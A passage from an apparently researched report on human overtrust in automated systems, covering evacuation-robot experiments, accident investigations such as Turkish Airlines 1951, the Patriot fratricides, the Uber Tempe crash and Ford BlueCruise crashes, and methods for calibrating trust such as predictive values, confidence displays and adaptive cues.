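In the real building the robot pointed and there was no crowd, so the closest virtual condition is the third row. In that condition, 19% followed the robot after a mistake, compared with 93% who followed or stood by the robot in the mock fire. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the two studies also differ in many other ways.

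### Why did people follow it?

People may not have realised they had a choice. In the survey after the mock fire, many said they hadn't noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. The results from the virtual office support this explanation. When there was no crowd to follow instead, the leading robot's mistake reduced the share of people who followed it from 75% to 60%, which could be due to chance. When there was a crowd, the mistake reduced that share from 45% to 12%. People may need an alternative before they act on their doubts. People in the maze studies were also asked whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them that they could refuse.

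People may also have followed the robot because they were in an experiment. Several said that the danger was part of the study, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. If someone is sure that a university won't let them get hurt, L is close to zero, and following the researchers' robot is just polite. Feeling safe can't fully explain the contrast, because people who used a simulation at home had even less to fear and still abandoned the robot. But it's probably easier to disappoint a researcher online than one in the same building.

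Stress is a third possible cause. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and easily influenced, and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. If so, simulations would underestimate how many people follow the robot. But participants in the mock fire followed it whether or not they found the fire realistic, which is hard to explain if stress is the main cause.

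According to GTRI, the researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure. The dormitory study makes this plausible, but the mock fire didn't test it. A cart with an illuminated arrow would have been a useful comparison, because if people had followed that too, their behaviour would be weak evidence about robots in particular.

Finally, some people may have judged the robot's abilities separately, since a robot that can't find a meeting room might still have a correct map of the exits. Most participants said they had noticed the earlier mistake, but they may not have thought it relevant to an evacuation. Such component-specific trust would not be obviously foolish, because the robot did point to a real exit.

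When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own behavior. The experiment therefore shows that people will rely on a robot that has just failed in front of them, but it doesn't show that they trusted it. Wagner still draws the stronger conclusion in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they shouldn't.

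### Overtrust in a machine with many parts

None of these experiments asked people to judge several parts of one robot, so applying them to our operator takes some guesswork.

Operators may judge the parts of a system they can't see by the parts they see working well. If the camera picture is sharp and the planner's routes make sense, an operator may assume that the fault alarm is equally good, although it has hardly ever had to sound. In the first table of this report, sensing and planning have success rates of 0.98 and 0.97, and the alarm 0.84. An operator who assumed the alarm's success rate was the average of the other two would overtrust it by about 0.13. Experiments have tested part of this explanation. People's estimates of an AI's accuracy at one job carried over to the next in Biswas and colleagues' study, and good advice from one robot raised trust in another in Hei and colleagues'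 study. Extending these findings to a part that people never see working is an inference. Ullrich and colleagues discuss drivers who assume that a car that handles one situation will handle another, but the feeder in their study had only one job.

The alarm itself can reduce checking, and the evidence for this step is stronger. The automated routine in the 1993 flight simulation did much the same job as the robot's fault alarm, and people with other work to do often failed to notice what it missed. One alarm covering five parts could therefore leave all five unwatched, though the experiment did not test this.

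A faulty part might also lead the operator to rely more on the other parts. If the gripper needs constant help, it takes up the operator's attention, as the radio messages did in the search experiment. The operator may then accept whatever the thermal sensor reports without trusting it any more than before. This would partly hide the pull-down effect from a researcher who measured only reliance.

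Backups are the most worrying case because designers add them to make the machine safer. Suppose a thermal sensor misses 10% of survivors. After each scan that finds nobody, the operator lowers a microphone into the rubble, which catches 70% of the people the sensor missed. The team then misses 3 survivors in 100. Now the designers add a second sensor that also misses 10%. The table shows how many survivors the team would miss, depending on whether the operator keeps using the microphone and on how many of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as smoke:

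| Misses with a common cause | Operator keeps checking | Operator stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 in 100 | 1.0 in 100 |
| 10% | 0.5 in 100 | 1.8 in 100 |
| 50% | 1.6 in 100 | 5.3 in 100 |

The figures are invented, and none of the experiments above measured how much less people check when they have a backup. But if the operator stops checking altogether and more than about a quarter of the misses have a common cause, the team will miss more survivors with two sensors than with one.

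## What do accidents and operational use show?

Accident investigators can rarely measure how much an operator trusted a machine, but they can often reconstruct what each component did and what the operator could see at the time. Their reports also cover people in real danger, unlike nearly all the experiments.

### A faulty altimeter and a working autothrottle

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people and injuring 120.

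The plane had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left one showed −8 feet during the approach. The plane was actually at 1,950 feet, as AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, which the Board commissioned, traced what followed:

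1. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, always took its height from the left altimeter. It cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown, and stopped holding the selected speed.
2. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter. It kept the plane on the descent path to the runway.
3. With the engines idling, the plane kept losing speed. The autopilot didn't correct this, because maintaining speed was the autothrottle's job.
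4. A stall warning finally alerted the crew, but too late for them to recover.

For the first 70 seconds, the plane's behaviour would have seemed normal. Air traffic control had turned it towards the runway too close and too high, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time, which requires idle power. The display showed "RETARD", a word that also appears in a normal descent mode, and no light or message indicated that an altimeter had failed. Over the next 30 seconds, the speed fell below the selected landing speed. The speed display showed this, but the crew were completing the landing checklist. Dekker points out that they had to notice the absence of a change, since the plane kept slowing down.

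The crew knew about the problem with the left altimeter and had discussed it during the descent. They had also engaged the right-hand autopilot, possibly to keep the fault from affecting the automation. Boeing's manuals and training implied that this would be enough, because neither mentioned that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter.

If that was their reasoning, their trust was component-specific and as accurate as their information allowed. Their distrust should have spread only to the autothrottle, but they had no way of knowing that. The autothrottle's record wouldn't have helped, since it worked as designed on a false input. An operator who judges each component by its past failures can miss a fault that passes from a bad component to a good one.

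Accounts of the accident differ in emphasis. In *Automation at Odds*, a summary of the Board's final report, Lacagnina (2010) writes that the pilots did not heed the falling airspeed until the stall warning and then reacted incorrectly and without coordination. The Board attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances". Dekker, however, found no good evidence of a breakdown in teamwork. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and a third pilot was in the cockpit to observe (Lacagnina, 2010). Dekker argues that if those three could miss the falling airspeed, few airlines can count on their own crews to do better.

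The altimeter had also malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb. Albright, an aviation accident writer, says radio altimeters were the airline's most common maintenance complaint on this type of plane. Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could cut the engines to idle in flight, but reasoned that other cockpit indications would alert the crew. The pilots were therefore the backup for a known fault that nobody had fully explained to them. After the accident, Boeing gave advice that amounted to telling pilots to mistrust the automation and watch it more closely. Dekker objects to this advice because a single fault could still cause the same chain of events.

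### Patriot crews who had a minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its crew can approve or stop a launch, or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the plane, but nobody died.

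Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A second component, identification friend or foe, should have caught the error. It sends a coded radio signal to which a friendly plane replies, but the battery received no valid reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide whether the object was about to hit them.

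The inquiry also noted that the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. Any overtrust was therefore a result of army training.

The same task force pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook a friendly plane for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles it reported would be friendly planes. A crew that knew the software was almost always right about planes could still badly overtrust its missile reports.

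### A test car that left emergency braking to a person

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, shows that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the system tracked her until the crash. At 45 mph, a car travels about 370 feet in that time.

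The software failed at the next steps, never correctly classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicting her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators as saying that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. The design also ruled out emergency braking to soften the impact, which Uber left to the person in the driver's seat.

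Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off, which left the operator as the only safeguard. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, and the car avoided it in 17, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The operator had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console and looked towards it for a long time. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

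The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's two systems available while its own software was driving.

### Hands-free driving and stationary cars

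On 31 March 2026, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es in 2024. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved highways while the driver watches the road without holding the wheel. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary car, which then struck another car, and two people died.

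The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes enough data to follow the components separately:

| Component | Relevant limit | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Above 65 mph, doesn't brake for vehicles it has never detected moving | Held about 75 mph | Held about 72 mph |
| Emergency braking | Needs high confidence from radar and camera together | Didn't brake | Sensors found the car 0.4 seconds before impact, but confidence was too low to brake |
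| Collision warning | Needs less certainty than braking | No data; the driver recalled no alert | System requested an alert in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Driver monitor | Alerts after 5 seconds of looking away | Rated the driver attentive | Recorded the driver's eyes as on the road |

A stationary vehicle, high speed and darkness made the first three unreliable together, although a driver might think of them as separate layers of protection. A common cause can disable redundant sensors in much the same way. Ford chose the cruise control's limit deliberately, to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges, which could make a car brake suddenly in fast traffic. The owner's manual warned drivers that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but didn't mention the 65 mph limit.

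The car had also done well in standard emergency braking tests. In those tests, cars approached a stationary vehicle at no more than about 50 mph, so a good score was little evidence of what would happen at 75.

The driver monitor was supposed to ensure that the driver caught what the other parts missed. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the centre screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station, for 4 seconds and at the road for 1. No look at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. The monitor still classified him as attentive, because a 0.2-second look reset its timer. In principle, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert.

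In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the monitor classified looking at the phone as looking through the windshield. According to Newsday, Ford says BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. Both crashes show that people can put too much trust in a component meant to check the operator.

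The NTSB attributed both drivers' distraction partly to overreliance on the automation. It believed that the San Antonio driver understood the system's limits, because he had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and had shown knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he declined an NTSB interview and a driver can know that he must watch the road without knowing that the cruise control won't brake for a stationary car above 65 mph.

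### Is complacency an explanation or hindsight?

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that "automation complacency" is folk psychology that locates the fault in the operator's mind. The Tempe car had completed its test route 72 times, and Green considers a loss of vigilance inevitable after so many routine runs. He agrees with the NTSB's analysis but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the operator as the probable cause. Dekker warns that hindsight makes it easy to see what pilots should have done, and argues that a human-factors investigation should ask why their actions made sense at the time.

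Complacency can also be a circular explanation. If investigators infer it because an operator missed a hazard, they can't then use complacency to explain the miss. They need separate evidence that the operator checked less than the situation required, given what the operator could have known.

There is little evidence of complacency on flight 1951, and the label would add little to an account of what happened. The crew had some reason to think they had dealt with the fault, and all three pilots missed the falling speed while at least two of them had other work to do.

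The Patriot crew don't fit the description either. They were paying attention and acted on a classification they had been trained to trust. Automation bias is a better term, though they had so little other information that they may have had nothing better to follow.

The San Antonio crash provides the strongest evidence of complacency. Alerts and eye-tracking data show that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. At his speed, he could have seen the Honda clearly for about 12 seconds. Another driver, whose car had no cruise control, had just changed lanes to avoid it. These facts don't depend on judging him by the outcome. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead also avoided the stationary cars, but lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford driver's estimated blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08,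 so her failure to react might have had little to do with trust.

In Tempe, video showed the operator looking away for a long time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to react. Complacency fairly describes her behaviour, but Green is right that it doesn't settle who was responsible. In the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, groups of people with steady automation and other work to do monitored poorly, so Uber could have expected the same from any operator. Even if none of the 72 runs had a dangerous failure, they couldn't rule out a rate of one in 24 at the usual 95% confidence level.

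The causes can be separated roughly as follows:

| Case | Overtrust | Missing information | Design | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1951 | Little evidence | Which altimeter fed the autothrottle | One bad sensor could cut power to idle | Repeated altimeter faults; late turn towards the runway |
| Patriot and Tornado | Probable, through training | No wider view of the airspace | Classification that could mistake a plane for a missile | Training to engage early |
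| Tempe | Probable | Little evidence | No emergency braking | Weak oversight; no remedy for complacency |
| San Antonio | Probable | Cruise control's 65 mph limit | Brief glances reset the monitor | No federal guidelines for such systems |
| Philadelphia | Possible, alongside alcohol | Same limit | Monitor couldn't detect the phone | Same gap in guidelines |

The "probable" judgements in the second column are based on behaviour, since nobody measured these operators' trust. People also look at their phones when they drive by hand, but the NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did so more with partial automation on, which suggests that the automation contributes. In another study it cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their partly automated cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer makes that much difference, overtrust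 is probably not only a failing of individual drivers.

Accident reports can't show how common overtrust is, because they leave out drivers who look away half the time and get home safely. Researchers have to study machines in ordinary use to find that out.

### Test pilots and a system that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 fighter when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid hitting the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system and had worked on it for a median of 2.5 years.

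The 1.5-second limit came from flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and rated how anxious they felt. Pilots said the system didn't activate before they would have acted themselves, so it didn't interfere with their flying. Koltai and colleagues consider the near absence of false activations important for trust, which fits the experiments in which false alarms made people less willing to rely on aids.

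Eleven pilots marked their trust at the start and at the end on a graph with a line for ideal calibration. They tended to start well below the line and finish just under it. Pilots described a healthy scepticism towards new systems as part of their training. Finishing near the line doesn't establish that their trust was well calibrated, because the graph compared trust with the capability that pilots *thought* the system had. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have been on the line. These pilots had helped to develop the system, which may have made them more favourable towards it.

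Some pilots showed signs of overtrust or undertrust. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. If the system encourages pilots to take more risks, some of its safety benefit could disappear. Several others thought it would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

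The interviews also revealed an unusual trust problem, in which people confused the system with others. Some had heard that a crash showed the system didn't work, but the plane that crashed didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with the system when they had used a different one. The names were similar and full of acronyms. People can match their trust in a component to its record only if they know which component the record belongs to.

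### Signallers who trusted the system in normal running

Automatic Route Setting, used on parts of the British railway for decades, sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late trains get priority. Signallers watch it and can step in by setting a route first, disabling it on one stretch of track or switching it off. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it from experience.

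Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers with at least five years' experience of the system, three of them twice. In each 90-minute observation, they recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. The time spent on unrelated things ranged from 4% to 66%, although the three observations at each workstation took place at the same time of day with similar traffic. No signaller left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

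All of the signallers agreed that the system performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral on average, which does not show this difference, just as a single rating of a whole robot may not show differences between its parts.

Their behaviour was consistent with this, as only one observed signaller chose not to use the system. Earlier research by the same group had found that signallers seldom switch it off completely, except in extreme disruption, but often intervene to steer its decisions. Balfe and colleagues didn't observe enough disruption to test whether trust and behaviour changed together between conditions. Of the 24 sessions, 13 ran entirely smoothly and only three had more serious problems.

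Signallers who intervened less reported more trust and said they understood the system better. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical work, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence, which laboratory studies emphasise. The evidence for that ranking is thin. They compared high- and low-intervention groups of only five to eight people each on 19 statements for each of three activities. Nine of the 57 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about three. If everyone agrees about when the system performs well, ratings of its competence can't explain why some people intervene more than others. Intervening often might also make a system seem harder to predict, rather than result from finding it unpredictable.

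Unlike the Ford drivers, the signallers could easily recognise disruption, because they deal with late trains and failed equipment all day, and they had years to learn how the automation handled it. A driver might travel thousands of miles on straight, quiet highways, correctly learn to trust the car there, and never meet a stationary vehicle that it won't brake for.

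## Which measures bring trust closer to actual performance?

Railway signallers had years to learn when their automation performs badly, but a new operator of a search robot needs to learn this faster. The simplest way is to give the operator a performance figure from the manufacturer's tests, which requires nothing of the robot while it works. A live confidence display requires the robot to estimate its own chance of success, and adaptive cues require it to also estimate how much the operator relies on it.

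### Which figure should operators get?

A manufacturer can truthfully describe the same alarm with very different numbers. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport security aid that sounds for 95% of bags with a threat and stays silent for 95% of harmless ones. Suppose 1% of bags contain a threat and 10,000 bags pass through:

1. The alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 bags that contain a threat.
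2. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags.
3. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are therefore genuine, which is 16%.
4. The aid stays silent for 9,410 bags and misses a threat in 5 of them, so its silence is right 99.95% of the time.

The 95% figure is accurate, but an officer who hears the alarm needs the 16% figure. The chance that an alarm or a silence is right is its predictive value. It has a drawback, which is that it changes with how common threats are, even if the aid stays the same:

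| Bags with a threat | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 89% | 97.8% |

If a manufacturer tested a thermal sensor with these error rates on rubble piles, 30% of which hid a dummy, it could truthfully claim that 89% of the sensor's alarms were correct. In a real building where 1% of the scanned spots contain a person, about five out of six alarms would be false.

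Du and colleagues tested which figures help most. Sixty students steered simulated drones and looked for people in the drones' pictures, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent. It was right 74% of the time in one block of 50 trials and 90% in the other. Each student received one kind of information about it. The table shows how often they accepted the detector's silence without looking at the pictures:

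| Information | Figures for the 74% detector | Silences accepted, 74% detector | Silences accepted, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 47% | 80% |
| Predictive values (alarm, silence) | 54%, 92% | 84% | 91% |
| Hit rate and correct-silence rate | 87%, 69% | 38% | 60% |

Students who knew only the hit and correct-silence rates checked the most, steered worst and had the lowest combined scores. The kind of information students received therefore affected checking, which is one part of reliance, but had no clear effect on trust ratings, on how well they spotted threats, or on how often they accepted an alarm without looking. Some students said they found steering boring and preferred looking at the pictures.

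Du and colleagues treat the predictive value of silence as the ideal acceptance rate, so an operator whose detector is right about 92% of silences should accept 92% of them. That can't be correct, because the operator doesn't know which 8 silences in 100 are misses, and checking 8 at random would find fewer than one on average. If the silences are indistinguishable, the operator should check all of them when the expected loss from accepting one (p × L) exceeds the loss from checking it (c), and otherwise check none. In this experiment, a missed threat lost 5 points, so checking every silence could gain at most 0.4 points per trial, and accepting nearly all of them was sensible. In a rescue, where a miss could lead to a death, the same 92% predictive value would be a reason to check every silence.

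Earlier studies had mixed results, and Du and colleagues suspect that one reason is that they showed people different statistics. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson gave people a hit rate and found no sign that it helped. In 2009, Wang and colleagues gave people the predictive value of a friend-or-foe aid, which improved their trust and reliance. But in a 2017 sonar study, showing how likely each signal was to be a target didn't help people tell targets from noise. Hit rates might also help more if they were presented differently. Du and colleagues left students to guess how common threats were and used percentages, although other research shows that people reason more accurately with counts, such as "95 of 590 alarms".

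### Telling people what reliability depends on

An average also doesn't show which conditions make a machine perform better or worse. Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether explaining those conditions helps. In a virtual-reality exercise at the University of Central Florida, participants guarded the edge of an area while a robot searched it for objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and 10% reliable in others. Compared with participants given minimal information, those given complete information about the robot's reliability and what affected it relied on it more when it did well and less when it did badly. Making the consequences of a missed object more serious didn't change how appropriately people relied on the robot, perhaps because the consequences were only simulated.

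The drop from 90% to 10% was extreme, and the complete information covered both the robot's reliability and its causes, so it is unclear how much a bare statement such as "the sensor does badly in smoke" would help. Still, this is the kind of information missing from the Ford drivers' manual, which did not mention the cruise control's 65 mph limit.

### Practising with failures

Dealing with a jammed gripper in practice, rather than only reading that it can jam, could teach operators what a failure looks like and how to respond. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, describes repeated exposure and training as the most viable ways to keep people from becoming complacent. The 1993 flight simulation offers indirect support, since people whose automated routine regularly got worse were better at catching its failures.

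Rodriguez's own experiments tested how visible imperfections affect trust. In two studies with 526 and 529 people who used recommender systems, explanations and control over the settings could lead to overtrust, while lower reliability reduced overtrust. In a simulated robot task with 119 people, lower reliability could also help participants calibrate their trust because they noticed more errors. Trainers can stage errors in practice, where they harm nobody, but nobody should make a rescue robot less reliable to keep its operator alert.

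Staged failures could give operators the wrong idea of how often real ones happen. In the Beta model with the earlier starting values (a = 8, b = 2) and weights (2 for a success, 5 for a failure), predicted trust falls from 0.80 to 0.40 if a trainee sees five failures in ten practice lifts. After another 100 lifts with a 95% reliable gripper, it is 0.80, compared with 0.88 for somebody who skipped the practice. A trainer should therefore say that the failures are staged and give the true rate. Du and colleagues did part of this by telling students that the practice detector, which made four errors in eight trials, was only an illustration. Everybody had the same practice, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

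### Showing limits before use

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested a simpler alternative, showing people a machine's limits before they start. In the 2026 study, 418 British adults judged 15 predictions by an image classifier that looks for skin cancer. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. For every case, participants rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its accuracy.

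Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. The group that learned about distorted pictures differed from the group without examples in 7 of 12 analyses of how well the case-by-case ratings matched the classifier's performance. But the introduction explained only about 3% of the variation in that match, while the set of 15 cases people saw explained about 30%. The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand.

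Some of that difference probably arises because the classifier did better on some sets than on others. Even if everyone gave the same ratings whatever they saw, the distance between those ratings and the classifier's performance would depend on the set. The set explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5% more. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

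The warning about distortions was also hard to use, because people couldn't tell which of their 15 pictures it applied to. Telling our operator "the gripper drops wet blocks" would help more than "the gripper can make mistakes", because the operator would know when to take over.

### Live confidence displays

Unlike these measures, a live confidence display can warn an operator that the thermal sensor has become unreliable in the last minute, if the machine can estimate its own chance of success as conditions change.

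The best-known test is by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion flight simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response. This is good evidence because the participants were experts and stalls are a more meaningful outcome than trust ratings, but the study tested only one aid with one confidence display.

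In another study of icing aids, Sarter and colleagues found that accurate information helped people handle the ice better, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did without an aid. The harm was particularly large when the aid gave commands instead of describing the situation, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They suggest that in high-risk work, describing the situation may be safer than giving commands unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

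A confidence estimate can also be poor even if the machine's answers are good. Suppose two thermal sensors each misread 20 of 100 scans and report low confidence on 22, and the operator checks only those 22 (the figures are invented):

| | Errors among the 22 checked scans | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Good confidence estimate | 18 | 2 |
| Poor confidence estimate | 8 | 12 |

The sensors are equally accurate and the operator does the same amount of checking, but six times as many errors get through with the poor estimate.

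*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to estimate whether an image classifier's answer is correct. The first was the highest probability the classifier assigned to any possible answer, which designers often use as its confidence. This probability doesn't necessarily match accuracy, so a classifier can be confident and wrong. The second estimate came from a separate neural network trained to predict whether the classifier's answer was correct.

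In two rounds with eight people each, participants worked with both versions of the classifier, each 80% accurate. For every picture, the classifier either requested help or declined it, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Better self-assessment raised trust by about 40% and team performance by about 5%. Some of the extra trust was deserved, because a classifier that requests help with the right pictures is more useful, but the result doesn't establish that 40% was the right amount.

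The system also adjusted how readily it asked for help. In the first round, it asked whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by 5 points each time the person ignored a request and rose by 5 points each time the person stepped in uninvited. This rule would be dangerous with an operator who overtrusts the machine, because ten ignored requests in a row would lower the threshold to zero and the requests would stop.

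People may also believe what a machine says about itself when its performance contradicts the claim. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, online participants played a ten-round search game and decided in each round whether to use a simulated robot's results before seeing them. One robot scored well but announced that it wouldn't be able to identify targets in the next round, and the number of people who trusted it fell from 23 to 13. Another lost points in every round but apologised and promised to do better, and the number who trusted it rose from 10 to 18. Within about two rounds, people were ignoring the messages. These preliminary results from small groups suggest that a message can move trust away from performance as easily as towards it.

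### Adaptive trust calibration

If people stop paying attention to a constant display, a machine could instead warn them only when they seem to rely on it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, developed a rule for this. Let R be the machine's reliability on a task and H the person's actual success rate by hand. Let T be the person's trust in the machine, as an estimated chance of success, and S their confidence in doing the task themselves. The rule is

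overtrust: T > S and H > R

undertrust: T < S and H < R

The machine can't observe T or S, but it can observe what the person chooses. Under the rule, T is assumed to be greater than S if the person leaves the task to the machine, and less than S if they do it by hand. Designers have to supply H and R from tests or from models of the conditions.

This definition of overtrust is narrower than the usual one. Under the usual one, an operator who thinks an 80% reliable gripper is 95% reliable overtrusts it. But if they would succeed only 60% of the time by hand, they are right to leave the lift to the gripper, and the rule doesn't count this as overtrust. A choice can also be a poor sign of trust, since people may choose the machine because it is faster or because they have something else to do. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying H by a factor that reflects how willing people are to do the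 task by hand.

They tested the rule with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the picture themselves. Automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather. After six checkpoints, a storm began and its reliability fell to 50%, while people could still judge about 86% of the pictures correctly. An on-screen indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. The software gave a cue when somebody chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

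There were four kinds of cue, and a fifth group got none. The table shows the results for the six checkpoints in good weather and for the last six in the storm:

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct answers, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
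| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue hardly changed what they did in the storm, despite the thunder, the dark screen and the indicator. All four groups with cues did more inspections by hand during it. The written message worked best, and people who got it were significantly better at telling potholes from intact road than people without a cue.

The share of correct answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. But if people judge 86% of pictures correctly and the drone 50%, the choices in the table should produce 58% correct answers without a cue and 73% with the written message. The actual results were close to this. The benefit was therefore probably real, but with only six inspections per person, the study may have been too small to confirm it. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants because they hadn't completed enough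 inspections within the time limit.

Okamura and Yamada conclude that continuous information isn't always enough. Their experiment shows that most people who had the reliability indicator but no cue kept using the drone. It can't show that the indicator had no effect, because every group had it. Their result doesn't contradict McGuirl and Sarter's, since instructor pilots probably know how to use a confidence display, whereas these participants had only just learned to fly a simulated drone.

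The written message comes close to an instruction, so some people may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. The researchers didn't measure trust separately from choices, so they can't tell whether this happened. Even when a machine's estimates suggest that its operator would perform better, it may not make sense to hand over the task, because the operator may be too busy to take it or the estimates of H and R may be wrong.

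Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, a doctoral dissertation, also tested the rule on undertrust. Seventy people each did 24 inspections, with the weather changing after every eight. The table shows how often they inspected by hand:

| Weather | Cue | First eight | Second eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
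| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People given cues changed their behaviour significantly at every change of weather, while people without cues did so only when the second storm began. But Okamura tested each group separately, and a significant change in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The difference between the groups for the storm in the first two rows is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but uncertain. The last two rows suggest that cues matter less once people have had time to learn for themselves. In a third experiment, the method also worked when people shared the continuous steering of a drone.

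### Giving a cue only when it will help

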